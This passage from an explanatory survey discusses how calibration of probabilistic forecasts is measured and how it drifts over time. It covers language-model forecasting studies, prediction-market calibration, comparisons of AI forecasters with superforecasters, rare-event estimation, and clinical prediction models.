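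The problem was in the upper tail. In the strategy game, for quantities that can fall as well as rise, the correlation for the 90th percentile went from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the 10th percentile showed no such change. Scores based on a single threshold did not show this. When Merrill and colleagues turned the same game forecasts into probabilities that the outcome would exceed its median across games, and scored those with the Brier score, the correlation was +0.50, compared with −0.51 for CRPS. For measles, they used nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, and the more capable models did better at every one. The question "Will there be more than 5,000 cases?" doesn't distinguish between a forecast of 6,000 and one of six billion. Existing forecasting benchmarks for language models rely on questions of this kind.

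"Worse" here means a worse CRPS, which is different from worse calibration. A calibrated 90th percentile is above the outcome 90% of the time. Across all models, the stated 90th percentile was above the outcome in only 61% of the long-range game forecasts and 21% of the 16-week measles forecasts. The more capable models came closer to 90%, so their upper tails were better calibrated by the frequency definition.

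Both results can hold because calibration counts how often a forecast is too low or too high, while CRPS also depends on how far off it is. In CRPS, the penalty for a 90th percentile *q* is proportional to 0.9(*y* − *q*) if the outcome *y* is higher and 0.1(*q* − *y*) if it is lower. If there are 1,000 cases, a 90th percentile of 500 gets a penalty of 450 and one of a million gets 99,900, so one overshoot of that size outweighs more than 200 such undershoots. Something like this probably happened on measles, where three Mistral models averaged a CRPS of around 400 cases and several more capable models averaged over 100,000.

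In Merrill and colleagues' figures, the actual number of measles cases was above the language models' median forecast about 90% of the time at 16 weeks ahead. This doesn't fit well with their warning that the models will overshoot in routine epidemic seasons. The danger seems to be more that a model that usually forecasts too low will occasionally produce an absurdly high number. A health agency could catch many of these errors by checking whether a forecast exceeds the population.

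In most of these tests, the models also weren't told what they were forecasting. Giving them the country and start date changed the COVID-19 result from −0.49 to +0.39, and one sentence identifying the numbers as data on a communicable disease moved the correlation for 20-week measles forecasts from −0.50 to −0.08. Labeling the hyperinflation data made no difference, although four models recognized the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly about the 12 episodes. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices for the 1980s, it mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize them but still followed the trend, and its medians were about seven million times too high.

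The findings have other limits. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the growth had ended in a reversal, so they don't show how often models fail this way in ordinary use. The measles data avoid that problem, but without the three Mistral models the 16-week correlation shrinks to −0.20, which chance could explain. The game result held up better when the researchers left out any one company's models. Models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 may behave differently. It is still sound advice that an evaluation of forecasts should include both a score such as CRPS, which reflects how extreme the errors are, and a count of how often outcomes fall below each stated percentile.

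### What can stand in for missing frequencies

When an event is too rare to count, its probability has to come from somewhere else, and every substitute adds an assumption.

Simulation can supply any number of cases. Merrill and colleagues used computer-played games of FreeCiv, an empire-building game, partly because no model could have seen the outcomes in training. With simulated epidemics they could also change one factor at a time, which is impossible with historical epidemics. Simulation is therefore good for finding faults and their causes. Using it to estimate a real-world probability requires assuming that the simulator produces the event as often as the real world does, and in the same ways. In the simulated epidemics, a public health measure always began between day 70 and day 149 and cut transmission by 30% to 70%. A model calibrated on those would predict that every epidemic will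 be cut short. Likewise, if an AI agent completes 3,000 tasks in a mock office without an accident, that supports an accident rate below 0.1% in the mock office, but not necessarily in a real one.

Extreme-value theory extrapolates from fairly rare outcomes to rarer ones. Above a high enough threshold *t*, the tails of many distributions come close to a standard form, the generalized Pareto distribution:

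$$P(Y > t + x \mid Y > t) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A larger ξ means a heavier tail, and at ξ = 0 the formula becomes $e^{-x/\sigma}$. As Allen and colleagues explain, the formula requires the tail to settle into one regular shape as the threshold rises, which is a standard assumption. The estimated frequency of extreme outcomes depends heavily on ξ. Suppose 1% of outcomes exceed the threshold. An outcome would exceed it by more than 10σ about once in 2.2 million cases if ξ = 0, and about once in 15,000 if ξ = 0.25. A record of 5,000 cases would contain about 50 outcomes above the threshold, so the estimate of ξ would have a standard error of about 0.14. The data could therefore barely distinguish ξ = 0 from ξ = 0.25, although the resulting frequencies differ by a factor of nearly 150.

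Extrapolation also needs a quantity that varies in degree, as rainfall does. Whether an AI agent deletes a customer's database is a yes-or-no outcome, but a researcher could extrapolate from a score that rises as the event gets closer, such as the probability the model gives to the destructive command on each of many tasks. This adds the assumption that the highest scores come from the same process as the ordinary ones, rather than from a separate cause that appears only in rare situations.

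Breaking an event into more common steps is often the easiest method to explain and check. Suppose the agent can delete the database only if it has access, it then issues the wrong command, and a safety check then fails. If each step has a 10% chance given the ones before it, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Estimating each step to within 3 percentage points, at two standard errors, takes about 400 cases per step, or 1,200 in total. The result is still rough, because the product would be 0.03% if all three steps were at the low end of their ranges and 0.22% if all three were at the high end.

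The phrase "given the ones before it" matters most. A badly written instruction might make both the wrong command and the failed check more likely. If each had a 50% chance once the earlier steps had happened, the total would be 2.5%, or 25 times as high. To measure the later steps correctly, testers need cases in which the earlier ones have already happened, and these are rare too. Testers can stage them, for example by giving the agent access and a wrong command to carry out, but they must then assume that staged cases turn out like natural ones. They must also assume that their list of routes is complete, though the agent might delete the database in a way nobody thought of.

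Forecasters can test any of these methods on events that are only moderately rare. With a record of 100,000 cases, they could hide every event that happens less than once in 100 cases, use the rest to estimate the rate of a 1-in-1,000 event, and compare the estimate with the roughly 100 hidden examples. If the method fails, they have no reason to believe its estimate for a one-in-a-million event, and even if it succeeds, it has been tested only as far as one in a thousand.

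## How calibration is tested on forecasts of the future

A model's high confidence on a quiz question may only reflect that the answer was in its training data. This can't happen when a model forecasts in December 2026 how likely a central bank is to cut interest rates in March 2027. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, points out that questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet carry no risk of contamination from training data.

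The drawback is that nobody can grade a forecast until its question settles. The time between the two is the forecast's horizon. Some questions settle long before others, and a single event can settle dozens at once, both of which can distort a calibration test.

Much of the evidence comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Traders and journalists usually read a price of 70 cents as a 70% probability.

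### Questions that settle early

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 20% chance of happening within a year. The forecasts are well calibrated, so 20 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. A question resolves as "yes" on the day its event happens, but it can't resolve as "no" until the deadline.

| Months since the forecast | Settled as yes | Settled as no | Frequency among settled questions |
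| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 9 | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| 12 | 20 | 80 | 20% |

A tester who scores only settled questions after three months will conclude that the forecaster says 20% about things that always happen. The Brier score, where lower is better, has the same problem. The five settled forecasts score 0.64 each, while a reckless forecaster who said 90% for all 100 events would score 0.01 on each of the same five. Over the full year, the sound forecasts average 0.16 and the reckless ones 0.65.

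The wording of a question can reverse the bias. "Will the finance minister stay in office all year?" can resolve early only as a no, so if forecasts are scored before the year ends, well-calibrated 80% forecasts on such questions will appear to come true 0% of the time.

The safest rule is to score a question only after its deadline, even if it settled earlier, so that the yeses and noes from one batch enter the score together. A tester who can't wait could instead compare the number of events the forecasts imply by now with the number that have happened. After three months, the forecasts imply five events, and five have happened. This comparison assumes that events occur evenly over time, so asking the forecaster for a separate probability for each quarter is better.

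Questions about a fixed date avoid the problem, because a question about a share price on March 1 settles that day whatever the price is. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, generates many of its questions from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. It can publish a preliminary ranking about ten days after a system submits its forecasts, but that ranking covers only very short horizons.

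The bias can also return when an analyst counts the horizon backward from the settlement date. Suppose traders price the same 100 events correctly throughout the year. After six months, 10 events have happened and 10 of the remaining 90 still will, so each open contract costs about 11 cents. If one of those events happens a week later, its contract settles that day. The analyst will find that contracts priced at 11 cents a week before settlement always paid out. The prices were still correct, because no trader could have known which contracts would settle a week later.

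### When one event decides many questions

Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 70% chance of winning each of 20 districts. If the districts were independent, the party would win about 14 of them, give or take two. But districts tend to swing together. In the extreme case, the party has a 70% chance of winning all 20 and a 30% chance of winning none. The forecaster would be perfectly calibrated over many elections, yet the observed frequency in each election would be either 100% or 0%.

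Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent questions a clustered set is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of questions, *m* is the number in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. If a set has 1,000 questions, 20 on each of 50 elections, and the correlation is 0.5, it gives about as much information as 95 independent questions. The standard error of an observed frequency of 70% is then 4.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if all 1,000 questions were independent.

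Before the polls opened in Israel's October 2026 election, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave Gadi Eisenkot a 56% chance of becoming prime minister and Benjamin Netanyahu 27.5%, according to Israelinfo's *Миллионы долларов за ночь* (2026), a Russian-language news report. The first exit polls put Netanyahu ahead, and the prices reversed overnight. More than $70 million had gone into the main contract. The headline called this a failed forecast, but one election can't show whether the price was wrong, since outcomes priced at 27.5 cents should happen more than a quarter of the time. Counting every other contract that depended on the same result would make the sample look larger but add little evidence.

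### Replaying settled questions

To avoid waiting for outcomes, researchers often use questions that have already been resolved. They ask a model to forecast as if it were at some past date, and compare its probability with the known outcome. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the answer can leak into such a test. A model that can search the web may find reports written after the event. Each new model also has more recent training data, which may include the answer to a question that was still open when last year's model was trained.

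A leak improves calibration as well as accuracy. If a model remembers who won an election and gives that candidate a 99% chance, the forecast comes true and looks the same as foresight on a reliability diagram. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that several papers have used replays to argue that AI beats superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The article does not consider those results conclusive, partly because many of the papers acknowledge leaks.

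Ye and colleagues prevented searches from leaking later information by using a frozen archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, from which each search returns only material written before the forecast date. The archive doesn't control what is in a model's training data, so they used models older than the test questions. Testing newer models will require newer questions. Searching the archive still lowered the Brier scores of eight of the nine open-weight models they tested. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, from 0.234 to 0.179. Leakage therefore probably doesn't explain all of the benefit of search in earlier replays.

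The test set is less suitable for measuring calibration. The main results use forecasts dated only one day before each market closes. Ye and colleagues also selected questions partly by how well earlier posts supported the outcome that later occurred, which favors models that search. They balanced the set so that about half the questions settled as yes, compared with 17% of the markets they started from. By the base-rate calculation in the previous section, if a forecaster's 50% forecasts were calibrated on the original markets, about 83% of them would come true on the balanced set.

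### What market prices mean in different fields

Many tests of AI forecasters take both their questions and their human benchmark from prediction markets, so the calibration of market prices matters too. The largest study appeared as a preprint, *The knowability of the future*, and then in *PNAS* in October 2026. A team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University collected about a million settled questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering twelve fields and horizons from hours to years. Overall, events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time.

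*Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the study's abstract, which also reports systematic errors in "highly consequential areas". According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language report on the study, the platforms overestimated the chances of events connected with military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those connected with elections. These errors had little effect on the overall result, just as a chatbot's errors in two languages can cancel out in its average. But the error for wars still matters to a government that consults a market about a possible war.

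The study also found that calibration was already visible after the first quarter of a contract's life. As the event approached, forecasts improved mainly by better separating the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Forecasts made long before an event can therefore still be calibrated. A forecaster who knows little can achieve this by staying close to the base rate, as in the constant forecasts described earlier.

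Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found larger differences by field and horizon. The study used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi, a regulated US exchange. For each combination of field and horizon, Le fitted the relation

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the price in dollars. The number *a* captures a general tilt toward yes or no, and *b* shows whether prices are too cautious or too extreme. Perfect calibration means *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, so they are underconfident. The table gives *b* for Kalshi at four of Le's nine horizons.

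| | Last hour | 12 to 24 hours | 2 days to a week | Over a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

If we ignore *a*, a contract priced at 70 cents has about an 83% chance of paying out if it is a political contract one week before closing, and about a 64% chance if it is a weather contract in its last hour. In most fields, prices were more underconfident at long horizons. Averaged over all fields and trade sizes, *b* rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 at more than a month.

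These estimates are less certain than they might seem from the number of trades, because all trades in a contract share one outcome. Kalshi's 4.9 million political trades covered only 6,609 contracts, many of which must have depended on the same elections. Le allowed for this clustering and found that about half of the variation in *b* was noise. Le also counts horizons backward from a contract's close, so contracts that closed early because their event happened could distort some of the figures. The firmest finding is that political prices are underconfident, because this appeared on Polymarket too, with an average *b* of 1.45. But Polymarket is not a fully independent check, because both exchanges had contracts on some of the same events, such as the 2024 US presidential election.

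Le's result for politics and the *PNAS* result for elections describe different errors. Underestimating election events in general would show up in *a*, while excessive caution shows up in *b* and largely cancels in an average. If 70-cent contracts pay out 83% of the time and 30-cent contracts 17% of the time, the average price and the average payout are both 50 cents.

Markets also need participants who know the subject. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) report in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* that the markets forecast less well than simple baselines, and they note that traders typically lack training in epidemiology.

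### Calibration results for AI forecasters

Published calibration figures for AI forecasters are less common than overall scores. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) gives detailed calibration figures for five models from late 2025. Its benchmark, KalshiBench, consists of 300 Kalshi questions that settled in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each model answered yes or no and stated its confidence.

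| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Published ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 points | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 points | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 points | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 points | 0.297 |

All five models were overconfident, but most of the ECEs are probably wrong. The prompt asked for the model's confidence that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose, since it stated less than 50% only once, although 60% of the questions settled as no. When it correctly answered no with 95% confidence, the ECE calculation would have counted that as a wrong 95% forecast of yes.

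Nel's figures support this reading. In one table, GPT-5.2 is wrong on 27.7% of the questions where its confidence exceeded 90%, but in another it is right on only 33.7% of them. Both figures can be correct if the second is the share of questions that resolved as yes. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen show similar contradictions. The paper's claim that extended reasoning made calibration much worse is doubtful because it rests mainly on GPT-5.2's ECE. The overconfidence figures don't have this problem because they compare confidence in the chosen answer with how often that answer was right.

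Claude Opus 4.5 used the whole scale as the prompt intended, so its ECE of 0.120 is more believable. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same spread of forecasts would have an average ECE of about 0.06 on 300 questions. Early settlement may also have affected the sample. Collection ended in November 2025, so a market due to run into 2026 could be included only if it had already been settled.

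*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude and two Qwen models on 3,000 Polymarket questions, without web search. On questions that settled after June 2025, the Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall frequency of yes would have scored slightly worse, at about 0.216. The difference could come from good calibration with weak discrimination, or from better discrimination with poor calibration, so the Brier scores alone don't show how well calibrated the models were.

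Li and colleagues treat all of those questions as later than the Claude models' training data, but by their own list only Claude Opus 4.1's data ended before July 2025. Opus 4.1 still had the best score, so leakage probably explains little of the result. The newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse. These fairly old models worked from memory, whereas current forecasting systems search the news and combine several models.

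### Scores against the best human forecasters

Those systems have improved quickly. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a tournament series called FutureEval, which compares a team of the ten best AI systems (bots) with a team of ten professional forecasters. A head-to-head score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37) in spring 2026. In summer 2026 they scored −0.26 (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

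The score is logarithmic, so on yes-or-no questions −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. The spring interval, based on 99 shared questions, includes a modest lead for either side.

Individual professionals stayed ahead for longer than the team. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did. Adding weaker bots to a team also lowered its score, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. The spring analysis reports these scores in detail but gives no calibration figures, and the main findings for summer are also scores.

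Results on ForecastBench are similar. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the best of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, and p-values of about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A high p-value means only that the data don't rule out equality, and the institute says its results fit parity better than a lead for AI. These results also compare scores rather than calibration.

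In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a firm that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, criticized the claim. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison with today's systems relies on a statistical extrapolation, which the institute agrees gets less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although earlier research found that teams do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but these are real limits. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

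Good Judgment's other main objection matters more for calibration. About half of the dispute concerns ForecastBench's market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Systems can see the current price for these questions, and forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of August 2026. Of those with enough settled market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price they had received, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Without this correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters exactly as good as the price would appear to beat it by luck at the usual 5% level. The superforecasters didn't clearly beat the price either, though they and Cassi's system came closest.

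A system that copies calibrated market prices will be calibrated, and will also repeat the market's errors about wars and elections. Its record is then weak evidence of how it would do on a company's internal question, for which no market exists. Testers would have to withhold the prices to find that out.

Good Judgment also praises superforecasters for staying at 100% on an interest rate cut in September 2025 while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but one case is weak evidence, because a forecaster who said 100% scores better than one who said 92% whenever the event happens. To tell which number was right, someone would have to count how often such forecasts fail.

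Two forecasters can have the same score but different calibration, because better discrimination can offset worse calibration. Tournament organizers should publish reliability diagrams alongside the scores, since they already have the data.

### Conditional and causal questions

The questions in these tournaments are mostly about whether something will happen within months, but decision-makers often want to know what would happen *if* they did something. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought current systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

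Calibration on conditional questions is slow to measure because most of them never become testable. Suppose a model forecasts the chance of a recession if a certain tax passes. If the tax fails, nobody can score the forecast. If about 10% of the conditions are met, 1,000 such questions yield only about 100 forecasts that can be scored. Those 100 may also be unrepresentative, because the conditions that are met tend to be the ones that were more likely to begin with.

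A good conditional forecast can still mislead someone who is choosing a policy. In Alexander's example, the Democrats win an election during a bad economy, which then continues. The chance of a bad economy given a Democratic win would be high even if the win didn't cause it. To measure the effect of the win, an observer would have to see the same year with the other result. The institute therefore uses Freeciv, the strategy game from the previous section, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. This lets them test causal forecasts about the game, but not about the real world.

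### Fast-moving fields and distant dates

Questions about AI progress are a further exception. Alexander writes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One surprise is weak evidence of poor calibration, since about one in 20 events with a 5% probability should happen. Several misses on AI questions in the same year are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all depend on how fast the field moves. But errors in the same direction over several years are harder to explain by chance.

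There is little direct evidence on forecasts over long horizons. In the strategy game that Merrill and colleagues studied, more capable models forecast better at the shortest horizon and worse at the longest, at least by a score sensitive to extreme errors. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats such as nuclear war and pandemics, over both the near and the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. These results can't show whose forecasts for the rest of the century are right.

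Old predictions are not much help either. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an earlier review of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, found it difficult to learn much of value from them, partly because forecasters often stated them too imprecisely for anyone to judge.

Suppose a model now gives each of 100 events a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2040. The final count is 14 years away, but the forecasts have earlier implications if the yearly chance of each event stays constant:

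$$1 - (1 - 0.20)^{1/14} \approx 1.6\%$$

If the true chance by 2040 is 20%, one or two events should happen in the first year. If it is 40%, the expected number is between three and four, which is hard to tell apart from one or two. After five years the expected numbers would be about 8 and 17, which would be a useful early test if the events were independent and the yearly chance were constant. If the danger lies mostly in the 2030s, as it might for risks from a technology still in development, few events in the first five years would be consistent with both 20% and 40%.

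Researchers could shorten the wait, for example by training a model only on text written before 2010 and asking it about 2024. Ye and colleagues cite projects that train models from scratch on text up to a chosen date. This keeps the answers out of the training data, but the people writing the questions would still know what happened between 2010 and 2024. They would be more likely to ask about a pandemic than about the many things that seemed likely in 2010 but never happened, so the questions would have to come from lists people wrote at the time. Even then, the result would show only how well a model trained on old text forecast one 14-year period, in which a single financial crisis, war or pandemic could have decided many of the answers.

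## How calibration expires, and what long-run guarantees are worth

A system that passes a calibration test can lose its calibration later without any fault in the test. Take the earlier model that stated 80% confidence in every answer and was right on 90% of questions in one language and 65% in the other. How often it is right overall is

$$f = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$$

where *w* is each language's share of the questions and *f* with a subscript is the accuracy in that language. Three kinds of change can separate this frequency from the stated confidence.

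| | First language | Second language | Stated | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the time of the test | 600 answers, 90% right | 400 answers, 65% right | 80% | 80% |
| The mix of cases changes | 200 answers, 90% right | 800 answers, 65% right | 80% | 70% |
| Outcomes change for the same cases | 600 answers, 80% right | 400 answers, 55% right | 80% | 70% |
| The developer updates the system | 600 answers, 92% right | 400 answers, 70% right | 95% | 83% |

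A change in the mix of languages makes the model miscalibrated only because the 80% was already wrong in both languages and the errors canceled. A model calibrated within each language would have stayed calibrated. Calibration within groups does not prevent miscalibration when the outcomes themselves change, because the correct confidence for each group changes too. In the last row, the update made the model more accurate but less well calibrated.

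Even trivial changes to the input can make a model much less accurate and worse calibrated. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested a model called Laya on four sets of texts, then put the same texts in capital letters. Accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, and the average ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on the original texts lowered the average ECE on the capitalized texts to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalized texts lowered it to 0.116.

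Ordinary text changes more slowly. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) sorted test questions by date and found that two versions of GPT-5.6 did better on newer questions about the news but worse on newer questions about scientific citations. Across 19 open models, old test results predicted later accuracy less well than recent ones. These results measure accuracy, not calibration, but a model would stay calibrated only if its stated confidence followed every such change in accuracy.

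### Clinical prediction models

Medicine has the best records of calibration over time, because hospitals use the same risk formula for years and know who survived. EuroSCORE estimates the chance that a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) summarizes its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

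| | 2001 | 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Deaths per predicted death | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The formula stayed the same, so the higher predictions mean that surgeons were operating on riskier patients. If each kind of patient had kept the same chance of dying, mortality would have risen in proportion, to about 5.6%. Actual mortality was half that, so outcomes for comparable patients must have improved. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers 15 years of national data, reports that in-hospital mortality halved among patients in their eighties while their mean EuroSCORE stayed high, and attributes this partly to better anesthesia and care around the operation.

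EuroSCORE's discrimination showed no systematic decline, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.85, so surgeons could still use the formula to identify patients at higher risk. But an average hospital that used it as a benchmark in 2011 would have seemed to prevent almost two thirds of expected deaths.

Models that predict acute kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals drifted in a similar way. Researchers built seven models from 2003 admissions and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. Van Calster and colleagues report that the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and all the models increasingly overestimated the risk. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) reports that the overestimate kept growing for the regression models but stayed small for the machine learning ones. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction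 Models*, a thesis on the same hospitals, found that random forests and neural networks that predict deaths were also less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients. More flexible models may have fewer errors that cancel out only for a particular mix of patients.

A change in the overall rate is a poor guide to whether a model has lost calibration. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, fitted a score to a 2015 survey of US high school students and applied it unchanged to four later surveys. The score uses 14 answers, on subjects such as bullying and sleep, to estimate the chance that a student reported a suicide attempt in the past year. They split the change in the share of students reporting an attempt into two main parts:

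$$\pi_t - \pi_s \approx \underbrace{E_t[m_s] - E_s[m_s]}_{\text{different mix}} + \underbrace{E_t[m_t] - E_t[m_s]}_{\text{different outcomes}}$$

π is the share reporting an attempt, *s* is 2015, and *t* is the later year. *E* is an average over that year's students, and *m* is the score fitted to that year's data. The first part applies the old score to the new students. The second compares the old score with a new one on the same students. The table gives the results in percentage points.

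| | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change since 2015 | −1.19 | +0.34 | +1.61 | +0.90 |
| From a different mix | +0.37 | +1.10 | +1.39 | +1.92 |
| From different outcomes | −1.55 | −0.75 | +0.21 | −1.01 |
| Attempts per predicted attempt | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 0.90 |

The rate changed most in 2021, but the score was well calibrated that year because the students' answers had also changed and the score reflected the change. In 2019 the rate had hardly changed, and the score overestimated it by about 9%. The surveys also changed, which could explain part of the drift. For instance, the response rate fell from 60% in 2015 to 35% in 2023.

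A model's calibration can also worsen because people act on its predictions. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 30% risk of an event, doctors treat them all, and the treatment halves the risk. About 15 patients will have the event instead of 30, so the model will appear to overestimate risk even though its estimate of the risk without treatment was correct. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody observes what would have happened without treatment. Recalibrating to the new frequency could be harmful if doctors then read 15% as a reason not to treat.

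### Facts that change after training

A language model's training text ends at some date, its knowledge cutoff. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 95% on each of 1,000 questions about who holds an office, and 95% of its answers are correct at the cutoff. If 15% of offices change hands each year, about 72% of the holders will still be in place two years later (0.85²), and about 69% of the model's answers will be correct. The model hasn't changed, so its stated confidence will still be 95%.

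To stay calibrated without looking anything up, the model would have to take into account today's date, its training cutoff and how often each kind of fact changes. Its usual signs of doubt don't help it spot outdated facts. A former prime minister's name may have appeared in thousands of articles, so the model can be as sure of it as of a name that is still correct.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for other signs inside the model. They collected dated histories of 1,342 facts, such as who coaches a team or owns a company, and wrote 3,511 questions about them. For each of six models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, they labeled each fact by whether its answer had changed since that model's cutoff. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to predict that label.

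On facts the probe had not seen in training, its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the model. Methods based on confidence, consistency or signs of correctness scored between 0.49 and 0.56, close to chance. The probe's weights were also nearly perpendicular to those of similar probes for correctness and uncertainty, so it measured something besides doubt.

Questions about later years are more likely to involve a changed fact, so a probe could score well from the year alone. Elbadry and colleagues therefore used only questions about years after each model's cutoff. With all years included, the AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98, so the year would have inflated the results. The signal also carried over to new kinds of fact, with an average AUROC of 0.82 when they trained the probe on 17 kinds and tested it on an eighteenth.

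The models can't have read about events after their training ended, so the probe probably detects signs that a change was likely, such as a long time in office or an announced departure, although some training text may be later than the stated cutoff. In a simulation that checked 20% of the answers against an outside source, using the probe to choose which answers to check caught 63% of the outdated facts. Choosing by how often such facts change caught 49%, and choosing by the uncertainty in the answer's first token caught 45%. Random checking would be expected to catch 20%, so the result for first-token uncertainty is hard to reconcile with its near-chance AUROC.

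The six models are small and old, and current systems can search the web for such facts. A probe like this could help them decide when to search. But its output isn't a calibrated probability, because Elbadry and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of changed and unchanged facts. Anyone using it to decide how far to lower a stated confidence of 95% would first have to correct its output for the true share of changed facts.

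### When the developer updates the model

Users are unlikely to see how an update changes a model's calibration. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) checked the reports on more than two dozen model releases since GPT-4 and found no calibration figures in any. Developers who train a separate confidence estimator for their model also need to know whether the estimator still works on the next version.

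Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, using open models with published checkpoints, which are copies saved at several points during training. They trained estimators on early checkpoints and tested them on later ones, which contained more knowledge. They also built a "contrast set" of only the questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another gets wrong. The table gives the AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on general-knowledge questions.

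| Source of confidence | All questions | Contrast set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early checkpoint's confidence, reused unchanged | 0.839 | 0.500 |
| Estimator trained on early checkpoints | 0.880 | 0.748 |
| Model's own probability of giving the answer | 0.884 | 0.733 |
| Estimator trained on the later checkpoints | 0.890 | 0.795 |

Reusing old confidence scores works surprisingly well across all questions, because common facts stay easy and obscure ones stay hard. It is useless on the contrast set, because the same number can't be right for both versions. A developer who tested an old estimator only on a standard question set would conclude that it still worked after the update, even though its scores partly reflected how hard each question is.

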